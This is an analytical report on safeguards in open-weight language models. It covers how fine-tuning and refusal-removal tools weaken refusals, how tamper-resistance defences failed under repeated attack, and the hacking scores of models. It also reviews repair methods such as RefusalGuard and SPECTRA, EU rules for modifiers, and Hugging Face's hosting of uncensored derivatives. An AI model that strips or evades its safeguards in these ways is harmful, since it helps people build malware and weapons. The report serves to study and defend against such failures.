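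OpenAI's milder filtering had much less effect. OpenAI removed some hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. The two models did about equally well on biology after both were trained not to refuse. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may gain little by putting the biology data back, since leaving it out made little difference. They didn't test this, and they list further training on the removed documents as one way others might exceed their results.

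Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot saw the model's ability to exploit software flaws rise steadily during training, although nobody had set out to teach it. The company then removed security-related data from two later stages of training and kept the general programming tasks. It tested versions trained with and without this filter by asking them to build exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts at each. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the filtered version solved 81.0%.

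The filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the filtered model still succeeds about four times out of five. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so the filtered model kept about five sixths of the unfiltered model's gain. Moonshot argues that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is another relative standard, and it will permit more dangerous releases as the closed models improve.

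These results probably differ because of both the subject and the thoroughness of the filtering. Making a biological weapon depends heavily on specialised facts, which a filter can look for. Finding software flaws draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, so a developer can't filter out all of the relevant training without making the model worse at coding. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3, and that base may have learned a good deal about security before the filtered stages began.

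Little is known about how much capability later training would restore. The 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* are a lot for a hobbyist, but less than a thousandth of what developers use to train a large model from scratch, so the result doesn't rule out that a modifier with more money could succeed. Moonshot's comparison covers two versions that predate the release of the weights, and doesn't show how much practice on security tasks would recover the missing 9.5 points. Such training would be expensive for a model with nearly three trillion parameters, but a modifier could then share the result with everyone else at almost no cost.

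### Tests that overstated protection

Some researchers have tried to train models whose safeguards survive later changes to the weights. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2025 conference paper, re-examined two of these methods and found them weaker than their original tests had suggested.

The first method, Representation Noising, pushes the model's internal representations of harmful text towards random noise. Its inventors reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The second, Tamper Attack Resistance, suppresses knowledge about weapons and then trains the model to make relearning it harder. Its inventors reported that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and tests with 28 simulated adversaries, most of which used variations on the same kind of attack.

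The researchers, from Princeton and Google, reran the original tests on the inventors' own protected models, repeating each test five times to see how much chance affected the result. Both defences failed in some of the repeats. Under two of the training settings, the most harmful of the five results for Representation Noising was almost as harmful as that of a Llama-2 chat model without the protection. Small changes to the training software, the settings or the format of the test questions could also change the results drastically.

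Passing a single test is weak evidence that a defence works, because an attacker can try again. If an attack breaks a defence in 30% of runs, a developer who tests once will miss the problem 70% of the time. Five runs would reveal it 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Similarly, a developer who tests worst-case fine-tuning with only one training run may get an unusually weak result and mistake it for the most that fine-tuning can achieve.

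The paper also reports that methods meant to make a model "unlearn" information often leave it in the weights, where it is easy to recover. This is a reason to expect filtering data before training to work better than suppressing knowledge afterwards.

The paper uses the rating of a safe as its model for an honest claim. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could likewise state the budget, methods and number of attempts that its test covers. The paper mainly considers deliberate attackers, and says an imperfect defence may still make their work harder. A defence that fails against them could also still protect refusals during ordinary fine-tuning, which is much easier than stopping an attacker.

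### What government institutes test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also test open-weight models. Their results provide an outside check on a developer's claims but mostly describe the model as released.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before the planned release of the weights. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model for hacking a month earlier. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of 41 flaws on average. But it completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

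In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI took these measurements before GLM-5.3 came out, and warned that they could not be used to predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. GLM-5.3 came close to one of those closed models, Mythos Preview, within about five months.

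Both of these assessments cover only hacking, not biological or chemical weapons. NIST reports that CAISI's tests of Kimi K2 Thinking were broader, covering software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics as well as hacking.

Neither the K3 assessment nor AISI's comparison includes a fine-tuned version of an open model. Refusals hardly affected the results, since K3 attempted the attacks it was given, and when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused, repeating the request a few times was enough. The scores are therefore probably close to what each model could do without refusals, but they don't measure what further training could add. AISI acknowledges that it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and so probably underestimates them slightly.

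A developer could use these measurements to decide when to repeat its own worst-case test. If open models catch up with closed ones in four to seven months, a conclusion based on last year's methods and competitors needs checking at least that often. The developer could still use the new results to warn users and defenders about what people can now make from the old weights.

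## Can a skill be added without losing the safeguards?

A developer's worst-case test estimates how dangerous modified versions of a model could become, but it doesn't preserve refusals in the versions people make. Someone modifying a model in good faith can try to preserve them by adding safety examples to the training data, limiting what the training can change, or repairing the finished model. Better data and training methods have kept most refusals while losing at most a few points of skill. Repairs take only seconds or minutes, but their results vary much more, and some make a model refuse harmless requests.

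### Safety examples in the training data

Yong and Bach tried this on s1.1-7B, the reasoning model that generated excuses for users who made harmful requests. They took 50 random examples from STAR-1, a public collection of 1,000 examples of model reasoning about requests based on AI companies' usage policies. They added these to s1.1's 1,000 training examples and retrained the model from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the original settings.

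The retrained model complied with 4.9% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 80.2% for s1.1-7B. The Qwen model it started from had complied with less than 5%, so the 50 examples preserved nearly all the refusals that reasoning training would otherwise have removed. Adding the same examples to a Llama model's training cut compliance from 81.7% to 8.1%.

Yong and Bach report no loss of reasoning ability on tests of competition mathematics and graduate-level science. This fits the theorem by Chen and colleagues that a modifier can in principle keep the full skill if the safety data and the new task share no prompts.

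Disguised requests still worked fairly often. On WildJailbreak, a large collection of them, compliance fell from 90.7% to 19.7%. More safety examples of the same kind would probably not help much, because a Llama model trained on all 1,000 complied with 21.4% of these requests, and one trained on 50 complied with 24.6%. The safety data probably needs to include disguised requests too.

None of the experiment's four tests measures over-refusal, so the model may also have become more cautious about harmless questions. The experiment also doesn't show whether the effect depends on the number of safety examples or on their share of the data, so someone with 100,000 coding exercises might need 50 safety examples or 5,000.

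### Training that avoids the refusal directions

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, leave the data alone and restrict what the model can learn from it. They first run the original model to find a small set of directions in its activations that carry refusals. They then freeze the model's weights and train small add-on modules that edit the activations as the model processes text. If h is an activation before the edit and h′ the same activation afterwards, the training minimises

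(loss on the new task) + λ × (average of ‖P(h′ − h)‖²)

where P keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions. The second term penalises edits along those directions and leaves all others free. A larger λ makes the penalty stronger.

The table compares RefusalGuard with ordinary LoRA after training on harmless data. The compliance ranges cover three collections of harmful requests.

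| Model and training data | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard | Compliance, LoRA | Compliance, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 81.0% | 79.3% | 34–39% | 3.5–5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical questions | 79.2% | 77.5% | 33–38% | 4–5.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general instructions | 82.7% | 80.4% | 34.5–39.5% | 4.8–5.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, school mathematics | 78.0% | 74.3% | 39–46% | 5–7% |

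RefusalGuard lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 3.7 points. The drop was larger in a stress test in which the researchers trained models on just ten harmful examples. Qwen2.5-7B then complied with 72 to 79% of harmful requests after LoRA and 1 to 3% with RefusalGuard, but its accuracy in school mathematics was 72.5% with LoRA and 63.5% with RefusalGuard. Neither version was trained on mathematics, so this nine-point gap doesn't show how well a model can learn a skill with RefusalGuard.

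Most of the protection seems to come from the penalty itself. When Asif and Mohammadi Amiri trained the same modules on Llama-3.1-8B without it, compliance reached 41%. With λ at 0.1 it was 12%, and at 0.5 it was 7%, the same as before training. Task performance was 3.2 points lower with the strongest penalty than with none.

The paper's harmfulness ratings cast doubt on the size of the safety gain. After mathematics training, the RefusalGuard version of Llama refused 96.5% of requests in one collection, yet 24% of its answers were rated at or near the top of the harmfulness scale. These figures are hard to reconcile unless many answers began with a refusal and then helped anyway, or the two measures judged the answers very differently. For the LoRA version, 42% of answers were rated that harmful, so by this measure RefusalGuard prevented fewer than half of the worst answers.

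Asif and Mohammadi Amiri trained all the models themselves and did not measure over-refusal. RefusalGuard works only during training, so it is no use to someone who has downloaded a model that has already been modified.

### The Safety Direction Adapter

Han and Takahashi designed the Safety Direction Adapter for people who have a finished derivative but not its training data. From the base model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, they calculate a refusal direction v, of length 1, for each layer. They then change selected weight matrices W in the derivative by

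ΔW = λ·v(vᵀW)

The patch increases the part of the layer's output that points along v by a fraction λ and leaves the rest unchanged. In the main version, λ is 0.2 for the small models and 0.4 for the larger ones. Finding the directions takes one or two minutes on a single processor. The patch fits every derivative of the same base model, and users can load or remove it like any other adapter.

The study's main strength is that it tested the patch on other people's models, taken from the audit. The table shows the average change in score from the main version, and a higher score is always better.

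| Derivatives of | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing cyber misuse | Answering harmless requests | General ability | Mean of the four | Mean loss before the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 | 3.6 |

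With the patch, the small Llama derivatives recovered 2.3 of the 4.2 points they had lost. Their score for refusing harmful requests rose to 59.3, above the base model's 55.8, but they recovered none of the 9.5 points of general ability that had made up most of the loss.

The trade-off depends on how the researchers calculate and apply the direction. One version applied a single direction to all layers at full strength. This raised the Qwen3-1.7B derivatives' cyber score by 26.8 points, but the models then refused about 95% of harmless requests and lost 12.8 points of general ability. The main version had much smaller effects on these models.

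Even the main version of the patch made three Llama derivatives, Vikhr-Instruct, CyberXP_Agent and code-instruct, worse overall. Aegis gained 6.5 points, while Sushi-Coder, which had lost the most of the Qwen3-1.7B derivatives, gained only 0.1. For Vikhr-Instruct, Han and Takahashi recalculated the direction using everyday instructions as the harmless prompts, which turned a loss of 4.8 points on harmless requests into a gain of 1.2. The change also helped a second model, but they chose both models because the patch had worked badly on them, so it may help others less.

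Judging errors make the small gains doubtful. Using only one of the three judges can turn the small models' average safety gain into a loss. In one case, the verdict on Qwen3-1.7B-FC changed even though its answers before and after the patch both began by saying that something was "theoretically possible for malware authors".

On the small Llama derivatives, an older repair called RESTA had the same overall gain of 2.3 points. It adds the weight difference between the safety-trained model and a version trained to be unsafe. RESTA increased refusals of harmful requests by less (+5.9) but slightly reduced over-refusal, which might suit a customer-service model better.

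### Repairing safety in a specialised field

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, try to make a patch act mainly on harmful requests. Their method, SPECTRA, also strengthens the base model's refusal direction r. But it first finds the part of a layer's output that is most active on harmful prompts. If h is the layer's output and Π keeps only that part, the patched output is

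h + α(r·Πh)r

where α sets the strength. A harmful request should produce a large Πh and therefore a strong push towards refusal, while a harmless one should produce almost none.

The researchers tested SPECTRA on five public derivatives, without using any safety data from the derivatives' fields.

| Derivative | Compliance with harmful requests in its field, before → after | Change in skill, in points | Change in false refusals, in points |
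|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, medicine | 28.8% → 11.6% | 0.0 on two tests | +0.2 |
| Llama-2 7B, law | 17.0% → 6.5% | +1.0 and −2.2 | −0.8 |
| Llama-2 7B, finance | 8.5% → 7.1% | +3.3 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2 9B, medicine | 20.0% → 5.4% | 0.0 on two tests | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2 9B, finance | 71.8% → 7.0% | −1.3 | +1.3 |

Gemma's finance derivative improved most, answering 102 of 142 harmful requests before the repair and 10 after. The Llama finance derivative went from 12 to 10, which could easily be chance. All three Llama derivatives had refused all 100 general harmful requests before the repair, so users who ran only a general test would have seen no reason to repair them.

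The small increase in over-refusal is less certain than it looks. Chhabra and colleagues measured false refusals on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions, most of which even an over-cautious model should answer. A pharmacist's question about fatal doses would be a harder test. Chhabra and colleagues also tuned the patch's strength and the size of Π for each model. This tuning takes more work than using one patch for a whole family, and may explain part of SPECTRA's advantage over the Safety Direction Adapter.

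### Comparing repairs on the same models

SafeTune, the library by Seth and colleagues, is a tool for comparing repairs. It includes dozens of methods that act during training, on the finished weights or while the model is running, and scores them with the same tests.

In the worst case reported, training Llama-3.2-3B on code cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 78.1% to 13.6%. Adding a weight difference learned from safety training, a method called task arithmetic, raised the rate to 68.0%. Repeating the fine-tuning with a protective method raised it to 89.0%, and training the finished model against harmful answers raised it to 99.1%. The last two rates are well above the original, which is a reason to check whether those models also refuse harmless requests.

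Many methods did much worse. At least seven protective training methods barely beat ordinary fine-tuning, including Tamper Attack Resistance, which had already failed in repeated tests. One repair method, SCRUB, reduced a model's school mathematics score to zero. Seth and colleagues ran each test once, so small differences between the better methods mean little.

The strength of a repair can matter as much as the method. In one study, training Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 doctor-patient conversations cut its refusal rate on HarmBench from 87.0% to 57.5%. Repairing the model with task arithmetic at full strength lowered the refusal rate further, to 13.5%, and cut its score on a medical exam from 50.6% to 20.7%. At a fifth of that strength, the repair raised the refusal rate to 72.0% and barely changed the exam score.

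A method called SafeMerge, which blends weights layer by layer, gave the best balance for this medical model. It also restored refusals to 72.0%, and the exam score rose to 53.1%. But in the comparison by Chhabra and colleagues, SafeMerge raised false refusals by an average of 15.0 points, compared with 0.2 for SPECTRA. A hospital that checked only the refusal rate and the exam score could miss this increase in false refusals.

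A repaired model can also do well on general safety tests but still fail in the field it was trained for. Seth and colleagues trained a credit-risk model on 1,035 loan decisions. Repair and further adjustment raised its refusals of general harmful requests to 97.5%, above the original model's 91.5%. But 83.3% of its answers to fair-lending tests showed bias, such as justifying a decision by the applicant's sex or religion, compared with 66.7% for the original model.

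### Further fine-tuning and hostile modifiers

Other developers may build on a repaired derivative. Seth and colleagues say it is an open question whether repairs survive repeated fine-tuning, and whether their advice applies to models with an unknown training history. The main results for the 50 safety examples, RefusalGuard, the Safety Direction Adapter and SPECTRA don't cover a second round of fine-tuning either.

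There is little reason to expect the protection to last by itself. A new set of coding exercises would again teach the model to open with a direct answer, whatever the previous modifier did to preserve refusals. The next modifier can mix in safety examples again or reapply a patch, then repeat the paired evaluation. But they need to know what the previous modifier did, and a patch in a separate file is easy to leave behind.

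Someone who wants a model without refusals can leave out the safety examples, remove the penalty or skip the patch. In RefusalGuard's stress test, the penalty stayed on while the model trained on harmful examples, so the test shows protection for a well-meaning modifier whose data contains a few harmful examples by mistake. It doesn't show resistance to someone who sets out to remove refusals.

Chhabra and colleagues tested deliberate attacks, but only ones that change the prompt. One attack uses the model's weights to search for text that stops the model from refusing. SPECTRA cut this attack's success rate from 36% to 0% on Gemma's medical derivative, but only from 66% to 43% on Llama's legal one. The researchers expect that attacks designed specifically against SPECTRA could get past it.

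Han and Takahashi exclude attackers who can change the weights, and they tested only fixed prompts. They warn that others could use the patches to weaken refusals, so they plan to release them in stages, with a review of possible misuse.

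## Who must test a modified model and publish the results?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's frontier AI law requires anyone to check whether a typical derivative's safeguards have weakened, or to publish the findings. Without that check, nobody will know the model needs repair. The original developer tested a different model, and the modifier's training is usually far too small to trigger requirements under the EU rules. Hugging Face requires little of uploaders, and the company that deploys the model may have no right to any safety documents.

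### The original developer

The original developer knows what data it used to train the model, how it trained the model to refuse requests, and how much computing power the training took. It can run worst-case fine-tuning before release, but it can't test modified versions that don't exist yet.

A provider's duties in the EU depend mainly on the size of the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a general-purpose AI model is normally one that took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or video. Its provider, the company that puts it on the EU market under its own name, must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider that releases the model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the first two duties.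 The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of those models must also run adversarial tests and report serious incidents.

California's law, which took effect in January 2026, has a higher threshold. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that a company must publish how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks if it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. The law doesn't cover most open-weight models, and it can hardly apply to a hobbyist or small company that fine-tunes one.

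Even a thorough test by the original developer may reveal little about the models others make from it. Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a developer evaluates one set of weights, while users may run derivatives that would have failed the same evaluation. Nothing ensures that anyone tests those derivatives before people use them. Toh and Jain cite earlier work in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for less than $200.

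That evidence concerns deliberate removal of safeguards. Ordinary fine-tuning usually does less damage, but no test of the base models could have shown which derivatives in Han and Takahashi's audit would be the exceptions. Toh and Jain conclude that nobody should publish the weights of the most capable models. Their argument about testing doesn't establish this by itself, because it also supports testing the derivatives.

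### When a modifier becomes a provider

The modifier is in the best position to run a paired evaluation because it has both models, knows what it trained on and can hold back a bad version. Its legal duties in the EU, if any, depend on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025).

Anyone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model if they significantly change the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to *General-purpose AI models* by the law firm CMS. The Commission's main indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much computing power as training the original did.

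For ordinary training, a common estimate of the number of operations is

6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens)

Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction and four more when training works out how to correct it. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens therefore takes

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

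If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 10²⁴.

| Tokens used to fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter model | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.004% |
| 10 billion | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 0.4% |
| 2.4 trillion | 10²⁴ | 100% |

The first modifier could do about 24,000 such runs before reaching the threshold. If a rented processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, reaching the threshold would cost about $1.4 million. LoRA needs somewhat fewer operations than the formula gives, because it doesn't calculate corrections for the frozen weights.

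If a modifier doesn't know how much computing power the original model took to train and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields. In the example, this would lower the threshold from 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²², still almost 800 times what the fine-tuning used.

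It is less clear how the rules treat a small but dangerous modification. Another law firm, Orrick, points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that computing power is not the only criterion that could make a change significant. But the Commission's FAQ says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they pass the one-third mark. Neither reading is final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, but it will base its enforcement on them.

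The Commission expects a modifier that becomes a provider to document its own changes and the new training data, but not the whole model. If the modified model poses a systemic risk, the testing duties also apply. The FAQ doesn't list a duty to publish how the model's refusals compare with those of its base model.

The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, when the rules became enforceable (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

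The EU also revised the AI Act in 2026, with the Council giving final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a commentary from a European research project, the revision mainly delays some requirements, simplifies obligations for smaller organisations and widens restrictions on harmful uses such as sexual deepfakes. The simpler obligations might help a small organisation that modifies a model, but none of these changes replaces the one-third threshold.

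### A commercial derivative: Composer 2

Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Under the one-third test, Cursor would become a provider if its own training used more than a third as much computing power as Moonshot's, or equivalently more than a quarter of the combined total. Outsiders need figures from both companies to tell whether it did.

Cursor keeps the weights on its own servers, so customers can't compare them with K2.5's, as Han and Takahashi did with the public Llama derivatives. Customers can still compare how the two models respond to the same harmful requests, but only if they know what the base model is. The base model's name is therefore the most important thing to disclose about a hosted derivative.

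A company in Cursor's position couldn't use the open-source exemption, which requires public weights. If it counted as a provider, it would have to provide documentation to regulators and to businesses that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. An ordinary customer could read that summary without learning whether the model had become more likely to write malware when asked.

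### Is computing power a fair measure of added capability?

Before training starts, modifiers can calculate how much computing power they will use, and the computing-power threshold exempts nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model at home. A threshold based on test results would be harder to apply, because modifiers would have to test their models to find out whether they were required to test them.

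But computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification adds. Training s1 took 26 minutes on 16 processors, which is at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations if each processor ran at 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of such chips. Yet this training nearly doubled the model's score on a mathematics competition, and similar training made the follow-up model, s1.1-32B, about five times as likely as its base model to give harmful answers. Merging can add skills without any training, so it uses very little computing power.

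The measure can also catch harmless changes. A university that trained a model on a vast collection of texts in a minority language might cross the threshold without making the model more dangerous.

Orrick notes that the guidelines also don't specify whether several changes by the same modifier count together. Two rounds of training that each used 20% of the original computing power would together exceed a third, though neither would alone.

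Toh and Jain call computing power a coarse indicator whose link to capability shifts as training methods improve. They would let a high figure subject a model to stricter rules, but wouldn't let a low one exempt it. They would give tests of dangerous abilities more weight for the most capable models. This approach makes sense for modified models too, but only if someone decides which ones need the tests. The field of the new skill and the number of users would be better guides to that decision than the computing power used in training.

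### What Hugging Face allows and removes

Hugging Face can see every public upload, its download count and often its declared base model. It can also act against uploaders whom nobody else can identify. According to ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, Hugging Face's content policy bans content designed to gain unauthorised access to systems and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Uploaders must take steps beforehand to reduce the risk that their content could help generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas highlights no similar duty to check whether a modified model still refuses other harmful requests.

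When users flag a model as high-risk, Hugging Face considers making it less visible, restricting who can download it, asking the uploader to make it private or disabling access. Anyone can report a repository, but according to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, a report opens a public discussion. Reporting a dangerous model can therefore draw attention to it.

Enforcement has been uneven. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the platform had more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had marketed for offensive hacking. The same maker still had other models there in November, including a GLM-5.3 version that reportedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another uploader's GLM-5.3 derivative also remained, described as "built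 for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have produced working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

A policy that depends on what a model was "designed" to do is hard to apply to a model that will answer anything. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops the refusal-removal tool Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that the tool just turns a model into "an answering machine". He considers refusals censorship. According to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, Weidmann attributes most of the demand to legitimate research.

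Critics object mainly to the scale of distribution. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but thinks offering the modified models to everyone is unhelpful. He also considers such models useful to professionals who investigate software flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research underlies one way of removing refusals, wants people to be able to customise models without removing nearly every restriction.

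GitHub, which hosts software, has to make a similar distinction. It permits research on malware and exploits because of its educational value, but may restrict particular content in rare cases of widespread abuse. Hugging Face could base its distinction on how uploaders advertise their models. That would at least treat two models marketed for attacks the same way, though uploaders could easily respond by changing the description.

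### Why removing one copy achieves little

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026) identified 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, or about 2.4 copies for each original. Removing an original therefore often leaves compressed copies available, and these are easier to run on an ordinary computer.

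The people who make modified models tend not to be the ones who redistribute them. Garcia and colleagues counted at least 1,055 makers and 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the makers also redistributed models. Most makers published a single model, while three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies. They infer that action against a few redistributors would affect availability more than action against the same number of makers.

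Closing one of the three accounts, however, would mostly remove other material, because only 364 of its more than 26,000 models were uncensored copies. Hugging Face no longer hosts the profile or models of another of the three, which had published 936 copies. The study concludes that these models remain available elsewhere but doesn't count how many.

Many users don't download directly from Hugging Face. Garcia and colleagues also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. The instructions for 43% of them mentioned Ollama, a program for running models locally that has its own model library, while 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face.

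The study classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The exact share is uncertain because a language model sorted the applications and nobody checked its accuracy against human labels. Even so, an application's purpose is usually clearer from its description than from the model it runs, which limits what a model-hosting platform can learn about misuse.

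Even when a derivative's maker tests it honestly, someone who redistributes a copy may leave out the results, or keep them even though compression has changed the model. A rule about publishing test results would therefore have to cover copies.

### The company that deploys the model

The deployer knows who will use the model, what instructions it will run under and which tools it will control. The deployer can also test the complete product and add a filter. The modifier can't know which instructions and tools each customer will choose.

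The deployer often knows the least about the model's history. If the original model is open-source and below the systemic-risk threshold, its developer may be exempt from giving documentation to companies that build on it. The Commission doesn't normally treat a modifier that used little computing power as a provider. When both apply, a hospital that downloads a medical derivative may have no right under these rules to documents from anyone. Even when the original developer must provide documentation, that documentation describes the model before the medical training.

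Other parts of the AI Act cover complete systems in sensitive uses, and a hospital would have its own professional duties. These obligations can give the deployer a reason to test, but not access to the modifier's training data. A large customer can demand paired results before it signs a contract. Someone who downloads a free model has no bargaining power and must run the test or go without the results.

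### Safety cards and licences

Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card to fill this gap. It would record a model's ancestry, including its base model, any merging and any other models whose answers it was trained on. It would also describe the model's safety training and its responses to direct requests, disguised requests and conversations that gradually become harmful. Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model would have to update or replace the card, because safety properties don't automatically carry over.

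A study of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 found that nearly all had a model card and 75.2% had what the researchers count as safety-specific information. That figure is probably too high, because the study searched for keywords. Its list for chemical, biological and nuclear risks includes every form of the word "capability", so a card that praises a model's reasoning capabilities could count. A model's download count did not predict how much its card covered.

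A modifier could complete much of the proposed card without producing useful evidence. Numerical test results are optional, and a modifier can report a comparison with the base model by ticking a box. The card has no field for how often the model refuses harmless requests, so a derivative like Qwen3-1.7B-FC could look very safe. A short table of paired results for the two models would be more useful to buyers than several pages of boxes. The ancestry section is more valuable because it identifies the base model needed for that comparison.

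Such a card is voluntary, but a licence could require it. Only 21.2% of the 500 models came with an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses. More than 60% had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights to use and change the model and allows few such restrictions. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards and licences don't refer to it. American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that users could reach only through a link.

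Chae and colleagues would revise the Apache licence to include a use policy and replace the usual copyright notice with a model card. Anyone who redistributed the model would then presumably have to include the card. But it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights, and developers can rarely see what others do with a downloaded model. Broad restrictions might also disqualify a licence as free and open-source under the AI Act, and the developer would then lose its exemption from documentation requirements. A licence probably can't bind an anonymous uploader, though it can bind a company with a reputation to protect.

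### How much testing is reasonable?

Chae and colleagues acknowledge that compulsory disclosures often burden the people who write them without helping those who read them. They expect model cards to work better than consumer notices because people who read model cards are technically skilled. A clinic or a small shop that picks a model from a list is less likely to have that skill.

Testing is a modest burden for a company but a substantial one for a hobbyist. A small developer's paired test of 700 requests, some of them repeated, might produce 2,200 answers. If a person reads 400 of these at a minute each, the checking takes almost seven hours, while the training may have taken less than one. Researchers would face a larger burden if the duty covered every upload. Fraser and colleagues, for example, would have had to write a full report on each of their 150 fine-tuned models, and nobody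 would have benefited.

Original developers could reduce the work of testing by publishing their own model's answers to a standard set of requests, along with the settings and the judge used to score them. A modifier would then have to run the requests only on the modified model.

A duty to test makes the most sense for derivatives that a company sells, that many people download or that gain a dangerous skill. On Hugging Face, 1.5% of models account for nearly all downloads. That share would be about 50,000 of the nearly 3.3 million public repositories in November. Many of those aren't language models or derivatives, so fewer would need a test.

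Automated checks across the whole platform are possible for simpler problems, such as malware. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of every public repository that found five models carrying malware. Checking refusals takes much more work because someone has to run each model and judge its answers, so Hugging Face would have to concentrate on popular models and those advertised for sensitive work.

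For everything else, the platform could require uploaders to name the base model and either link to test results or state "not tested". This would take a minute and wouldn't stop anyone from publishing research. It would also correct an imbalance in what modifiers disclose. Makers of uncensored models already advertise low refusal rates because their customers want them. Examples include the GLM-5.3 version above and a model commissioned by Venice.ai that reportedly refuses 2.2% of the time. The maker of a coding model has no such commercial reason to measure refusals, and its customers are more likely to assume that the model still refuses what the base model refused.
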